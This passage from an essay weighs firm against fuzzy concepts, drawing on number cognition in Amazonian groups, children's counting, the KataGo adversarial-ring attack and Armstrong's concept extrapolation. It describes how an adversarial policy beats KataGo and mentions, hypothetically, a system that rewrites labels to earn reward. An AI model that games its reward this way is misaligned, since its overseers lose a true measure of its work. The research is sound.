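for the closest pair that a person can reliably tell apart. For 5 and 7 it is 2/5, or 0.4, the example given in *Why do we differ in number sense?*. It is about 1.0 at six months, when one set has to be twice as large as the other, and about 0.11 in adults. Newborns seem to notice a ratio of 1 to 3 within hours of birth, and monkeys and fish show a similar pattern, according to *Developmental changes in the association between approximate number representations and addition skills*. The ratio rule is better established than the individual figures. When Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018), in *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, compared more than 68 studies, the Weber fraction of young adults ranged from below 10% to above 60%.

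Rounding can't turn these estimates into exact numbers. If a person's estimates vary around the true number with a standard deviation of 15% of that number, rounding to the nearest whole number would give the right answer about 90% of the time for 2 objects, 60% for 4, 32% for 8 and 13% for 20. A digital circuit can restore its signals because the gap between 0 and 1 is wide compared with the noise. But the gap between neighbouring whole numbers is always 1, while the noise in the estimates grows with the number.

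### Numbers without a counting routine

Some languages have few number words, which lets researchers study adults who have the approximate sense of number but no routine for counting. Mundurukú, spoken by about 7,000 people in Brazil, has words only for 1 to 5. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 speakers and compared them with ten French speakers. The Mundurukú used even these few words loosely. They applied the word for 5, which means roughly "a handful", to anything from 5 to 9 dots, and used it for exactly five dots only 28% of the time.

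The Mundurukú were good at estimating. When asked to point to the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots, even the least accurate group, the youngest children, was right 70.5% of the time. The Weber fraction was 0.17 for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French. The Mundurukú could also watch two sets of dots go into a can and judge whether the total was larger than a third set.

In the exact subtraction task, participants saw up to eight dots, watched some of them leave, and had to say whether none, one or two remained. The Mundurukú were almost always right when there were fewer than four dots at the start. With eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, whereas the French speakers hardly got worse. A simple model in which people subtract one noisy estimate from another fitted the Mundurukú results over the whole range. So having words for numbers wasn't enough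 to make the numbers exact. Pica and colleagues think this is because the Mundurukú lacked a counting routine, which pairs each object with one word in a fixed order.

A study of the Pirahã, a smaller group in the Brazilian Amazon, had a more disputed result. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon gave seven of them tasks such as laying out as many batteries as there were objects in front of them. Their accuracy fell once there were more than two or three objects. But their average answers were almost exactly right, with a spread of about 15% of the true number, so they were evidently trying to match the quantity and could only estimate it. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities beyond about three.

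Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the matching tasks with 14 Pirahã adults, using spools of thread and balloons. They first showed that the language has no exact number words. When the researchers added spools one at a time, every speaker used *hói* for a single spool, as if it meant "one". But when they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six.

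In the matching tasks, participants had to put out one balloon for every spool.

| What the participant saw | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Spools in an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 |
| Spools in a line with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| Spools in a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Spools in a line, then hidden | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

With the spools in view, nearly all participants put a balloon opposite each one without error. They evidently understood that one balloon too many was wrong, even for sets far too large to recognise at a glance. They failed when they had to remember the number or reproduce it in a line running in another direction. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of quantities, and do not create the idea of an exact quantity. Gordon's participants may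 have made errors in the easiest task because the batteries could roll on his uneven table. However, a further retest found that Pirahã speakers made errors above three even when everything stayed in view, so the question remains open.

### Understanding a rule and keeping to it

A person may understand that adding one object always changes the number and still lose track of the number. These studies separate the two abilities, which a test score combines. American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?* reports that Pica attributes the difference between the Mundurukú and the French to performance, and that he objects to what he sees as Gordon's view that the groups differ in underlying competence.

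The clearest evidence for Pica's side comes from people who can count. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson gave Americans the same kind of matching tasks while a verbal task kept them from counting. The Americans performed much like the Pirahã. They still had the concept of an exact number, but they couldn't use the procedure that normally keeps their answers exact.

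Other groups fit this account. The Tsimane' of Bolivia have number words for large quantities, but individual adults differ in how far they can count. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (2022) reports that 30 Tsimane' adults each switched from exact matching to estimating within the range they could count. The paper concludes that language makes large exact number concepts possible, a stronger claim than Frank and colleagues made, but the same switch would appear if language only made those concepts usable. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, April 2026) reports on the Awetý, whose language has exactly twenty number words. Twelve speakers did about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on non-verbal tasks with up to 20 objects. The tasks stopped at 20, so they don't show how Awetý speakers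 handle quantities beyond their last number word.

People can also use tools other than number words to keep track of exact quantities. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes earlier work with Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well on exact tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, because they used the spatial arrangement of the objects. A herder can likewise tell whether any animals are missing by dropping a pebble into a bag for each one that leaves the pen and taking one out for each that returns.

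Language models show the same gap when they write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi and then lose track of the disks. An external record, such as a bag of pebbles or a scratch pad, helps in both cases. An agent with an inexact memory can therefore get exact results if it understands which record to keep. The Pirahã seem to have had that understanding in the easiest task, without number words, so their failures on hidden sets are weak evidence about whether their concept was firm.

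### How children learn what counting means

English-speaking children can typically recite the number words up to about ten before they know what most of them mean. If asked for five blocks, they hand over a random handful. Researchers who ask children for different numbers of objects usually find that they learn the meanings in a fixed order. Children first learn to give exactly one object, then two some months later, and three later still. Then, often between the ages of three and four, they realise that counting gives the answer, and can hand over any number they can count to.

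Children's concept of number is still incomplete after this change. In a matching task with US children aged three to five, those who understood counting made exact matches more often, but they still made mistakes. It is only at about five and a half that many children say that numbers never end and that you can always add one.

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey has the best-known account of the change. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she argues that children are born with some representations of number, but that none of them can express what an adult means by "seven". Learning to count therefore gives children a more powerful system than the ones they were born with. She calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It needs external symbols such as words, which children can learn in order before they learn what the symbols mean.

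In the case of number, the child begins with a list, "one, two, three, four", that means as little as a counting-out rhyme. The child then learns what "one", "two" and "three" mean from small sets. At some point the child notices a parallel, that the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more object. From three cases, the child concludes that this holds for every word in the list:

if a number word refers to sets of n objects, the next word refers to sets of n + 1.

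On this account, the essential ingredients of exact number are an ordered list, which is firm from the start, and small sets, which the child can already represent exactly. Exact number doesn't come from sharpening the approximate sense. Carey notes that the approximate system seems to take in a whole set at once, which makes it an unlikely source for counting objects one by one. Pica and colleagues instead described a "crystallization" of discrete numbers out of an approximate continuum. But they also thought that counting connects the approximate sense to small exact sets and to words, so the accounts share most of their ingredients.

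### Numbers that start again after nine

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that the child's conclusion does not single out the natural numbers. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the number words up to "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and have drawn the conclusion above. Fran then learns the usual words after "nine". A parent teaches Jan instead that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again.

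| Cookies on the plate | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fran | three | nine | ten | eleven | twenty-one |
| Jan | three | nine | none | one | one |

Jan follows the rule as faithfully as Fran does, moving to the next word in her list whenever someone adds a cookie. But she has learned addition modulo 10, which has only ten numbers, while the natural numbers go on forever without repeating. The evidence both girls had at the start fit either system, much as every short addition trace fit the false adder that stops at the fourth digit.

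Rips and colleagues argue that the twins aren't choosing between two hypotheses, because neither twin has met either continuation of the list yet. The rule mentions "the next word", which has no meaning for them beyond "nine". They therefore see this as a different problem from the general one that any finite evidence fits many rules, which Carey faces no more than anyone else. Fran gets the natural numbers only because she later learns a list with the right structure, and they think this list explains what the bootstrap was supposed to explain. They also don't accept that children would reject Jan's system because it uses one word for different quantities, since children learn the days of the week, which also start again.

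Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, rejects the contrast that Rips and colleagues draw between building number up from early abilities and acquiring its general structure. She argues that some of the proposals they criticise are detailed versions of the approach they favour. Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, question how far infants' skills with quantities lead to mathematics. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts Carey's account of integers and looks for other ways language could contribute.

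The objection shows that the inference from three cases is insufficient. It's a less convincing reason to drop the inference, since Fran still needs something to connect her words with sets of objects. Her approximate sense may also help her. Twenty-one cookies look very different from one, so a child who expects later number words to stand for larger sets has a reason to reject Jan's list. The fuzzy concept would then help her learn the firm one by helping her choose among exact rules, though it wouldn't supply the exactness itself.

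Even with it, Fran would not know how to go on after "nine". She needs the rules for building English number words, such as the one that takes her from "twenty-nine" to "thirty" and then back through the same nine words. In a study of four- and five-year-olds, children who had mastered a rule of this kind were more likely to believe that numbers never end. Some four-year-olds could produce number words beyond the point where they normally stopped counting. However, the study found no direct link between this skill and knowing that it is always possible to add one.

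### Playing Go without knowing what a group is

Go shows how far an agent can get without a firm concept that seems essential to its task. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid. Stones of the same colour belong to one group if a chain of neighbouring stones of that colour connects them. The opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Group membership is a firm concept, and a few lines of code can check it by starting at one stone and moving between neighbours of the same colour.

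KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human. Its network learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was weak enough for amateurs to beat.

The attacker lets KataGo build a group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The same weakness turned up in other Go programs.

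Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reads this as a sign that the networks never learned what a connected group is. The definition is recursive, because a stone belongs to a group if it touches another stone in the group. A short program can apply this definition to a group of any shape, while a network with a fixed number of layers may learn only an approximation that works for common shapes.

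David Wu, who developed KataGo, has suggested a more specific fault. The network may work out how many empty points a group has by passing counts from stone to stone. Each count arrives once in an ordinary group with ends, but in a ring it can travel all the way round and be added again, so the network may count three empty points as six. If he is right, the network has a systematic method that is correct only for groups without loops, which would be a shortcut like the adder's limited carry.

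A third explanation is that rings are rare in self-play. When both players have the same blind spot, neither exploits it, so the training data contain little to correct it. If so, training on more examples should fix the fault. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo trained on hand-made ring positions, another that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a third that used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. New attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the reliable attacks still used rings.

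The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board, is the whole cause. The first two results show that adding examples of a fault doesn't necessarily teach a network the rule behind it, though more varied examples might have. None of these experiments looked inside the network for a representation of connectedness, so Russell's reading remains a plausible inference from the games. The games directly support a weaker version, that whatever the network represents, it doesn't apply it to rings reliably enough to prevent their capture.

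KataGo's program contains the exact capture rule and removes captured stones correctly every time, just as a calculator attached to a language model adds correctly. But the network has to estimate which groups are in danger many moves before the capture, and the rule can help only when the search looks far enough ahead to reach it.

The evidence from Go is therefore mixed on whether capability requires firm concepts. On average, KataGo was much stronger than its ordinary opponents, even though it did not reliably recognise its own groups. That average means much less against an opponent who looks for the worst case. A human player who has heard about the trick can trace the ring with a finger and count, an advantage that has little to do with overall strength.

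### Yes-or-no answers from a fuzzy concept

An agent can give definite answers without having a firm concept, as Hampton (2007) explains for everyday categories in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, yet almost everyone agrees that both are birds. Other psychologists had concluded that typicality and membership must depend on different things.

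Hampton argues that a single scale of similarity can explain both typicality and category membership. The more an animal resembles the typical bird, the more typical people rate it. The share of people who call it a bird also rises with similarity, but only around a threshold, and then levels off at 100%. Robins and penguins are both well beyond the threshold, so both are birds. For 482 items in 17 categories, the share of people who accepted an item as a member closely followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The curve for "tall" has the same shape, with height in place of similarity.

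A fuzzy concept nearly always gives answers that look as definite as those from a rule, so a long series of correct yes-or-no answers can't show that a learner has a firm concept. The difference appears in cases that look borderline. Whether a tomato is a vegetable in the everyday sense has no hidden answer for a better learner to discover. But in Go, there is a right answer to whether the stones of an unusual ring belong together, and judging by similarity to familiar groups is the wrong way to find it.

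### Concepts that may have no exact definition

The definitions of worst-case loss and exact learning both assume that every well-formed input has a right answer. This may be false for some important concepts. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can’t Have Crisp Definitions*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues this about "cooperation", though its writer professes low confidence in the argument. The writer had been discussing how to define cooperation mathematically, so that developers could train AI systems to cooperate and regulators could forbid collusion.

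The essay gives an invented but plausible history of the word "cooperation". In this account, people found various practices that made their dealings with each other go better, and someone called one of them "cooperation". Others extended the word to similar practices in other situations, each time for slightly different reasons. The word now covers an irregular cluster of behaviours. An accurate definition would have to be complicated enough to reproduce all these historical accidents, so any short definition will be wrong in some cases.

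Defining cooperation as maximising the welfare of everyone involved would count two people who each do what is best and never meet. If the definition also requires interaction, it still counts a rich person who is forced to share with the poor. It also has trouble with members of a mafia, who cooperate with each other at everyone else's expense.

The writer thinks people can still define cooperation exactly for one kind of situation, check how far the definition captures what they meant, and use another definition beyond that. The danger is in applying a formula wherever it can be calculated, or in forgetting that there was an original concept. The essay's example is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, even though both would do better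 if neither did. The writer finds it absurd to betray an exact copy of oneself, and thinks people accept this because they are too used to the formula. Many game theorists would defend betrayal even in that case, so the example is contested.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first is that it is hard to prove that a concept has no short definition, and people sometimes find one that others thought impossible. The reader who raised this offered "playing Pareto-better equilibria" as an example, which roughly means settling on a stable outcome that is better for some players and worse for none. The second is that a fuzzy concept needs no exact definition if a useful firm concept is close to it. Mathematicians once had only a loose idea of what a function or a polyhedron was, and when this caused trouble in proofs, they replaced it with sharper concepts that worked better.

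A fuzzy concept may have more than one firm replacement, even in mathematics. For example, the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, which suggests that there are more whole numbers than even numbers. But each whole number n can be paired with the even number 2n, with none left over on either side, which suggests that there are equally many. Both ways of comparing sets are exact, and the everyday meaning of "more" fits either one.

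### Extending a concept to new situations

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has tried to develop a method for handling this problem. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he uses the term "model splintering" for when the features on which someone built a concept stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to cases where this happens.

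The theory of relativity changed the concept of energy, but the old concept had an obvious successor. "Temperature" has at least two successors, the quantity used in physics and the feeling of warmth that neuroscientists study. In Armstrong's view, a moral idea can have a fairly clear successor even when that successor contradicts what the idea's authors intended. For example, he sees votes for women as a fairly direct development of "all men are created equal".

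His example for AI uses pictures of faces. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". A system that earns a reward for "happy" pictures can go by the face or by the word. Once it learns to change the writing, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face, and the two rules then give different answers. The choice between them resembles the choice between "larger" and "at least as large" when the training pairs contain no ties. Armstrong wants the system to notice when its features no longer match and to produce several candidates for what the reward might mean, rather than silently settle on one.

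Unlabelled data can show a learning system which distinction to ask about. Suppose that every training picture shows one digit above another, either two 0s labelled "zero" or two 1s labelled "one". To a person, the label could depend on the upper digit or the lower one, but it could also depend on the left curve of either digit or on hundreds of other details. If the system later sees many unlabelled pictures with a 0 above a 1, it learns that the upper and lower digits can vary separately, and that it needs to ask which of them the label depends on.

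Someone who knows arithmetic can supply the right answer for ties between numbers. Armstrong doesn't think that human values have a "true essence" that would settle unclear cases in the same way. People's preferences about the situations they know or can imagine already contradict each other in places. He concludes that no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail, so how well it works must be found by experiment. He believes that a system with a good model of the world would find actual human happiness among the simpler explanations of its training data, but he acknowledged in the interview that he had not proved this.

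Even when a concept has no sharp boundary, some answers are wrong, such as calling blackmail cooperation. An agent could in principle be right about every clear case and still have no firm concept, because the remaining cases have no settled answer.

### Which tasks need firm concepts

Firm concepts are valuable in long chains of steps that depend on each other, wherever a rare input can have serious consequences, and, as KataGo's games show, against an opponent who searches for weak points. This assumes that the question has a right answer in every case, as it does in proofs, accounts and computer programs. There, a fuzzy concept can at best help find candidate answers.

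When the answer depends on resemblance or on how people use a word, a firm concept can make an agent perform worse. Someone who insisted on an exact height for "tall" would misunderstand a teacher who calls a five-year-old tall. A slight misjudgement of a borderline case also does little harm in such tasks, and the next judgement doesn't have to build on it.

People sometimes deliberately set an exact cutoff for a fuzzy concept. They mature gradually, but many countries let them vote from their eighteenth birthday. This rule treats two people born a day apart differently, but officials can apply it without judging anyone's maturity. An agent needs the firm rule to enforce such a law and the fuzzy concept to advise a parent on how much freedom to give a teenager. An agent that does both has to keep the two distinct.

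A capable agent therefore needs some firm concepts, or reliable access to something that applies them for it, but has no reason to make all its concepts firm. It also has to recognise which kind to use for a given question, which is usually a fuzzy judgement itself, and a mistake in either direction can be harmful. KataGo's network in effect relied on resemblance where a rule was available, while a regulator who wrote "maximises joint welfare" into a law against collusion would be using a fuzzy concept where a firm one was needed.

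The order in which an agent acquires fuzzy and firm concepts seems flexible. Children estimate before they count, but the count list and the small sets they rely on are exact from the start, and the grid controllers skipped estimation. Estimates remain useful after a person learns the exact method. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper, misplaces a digit and gets 905 will notice the answer is far too large and redo the sum.
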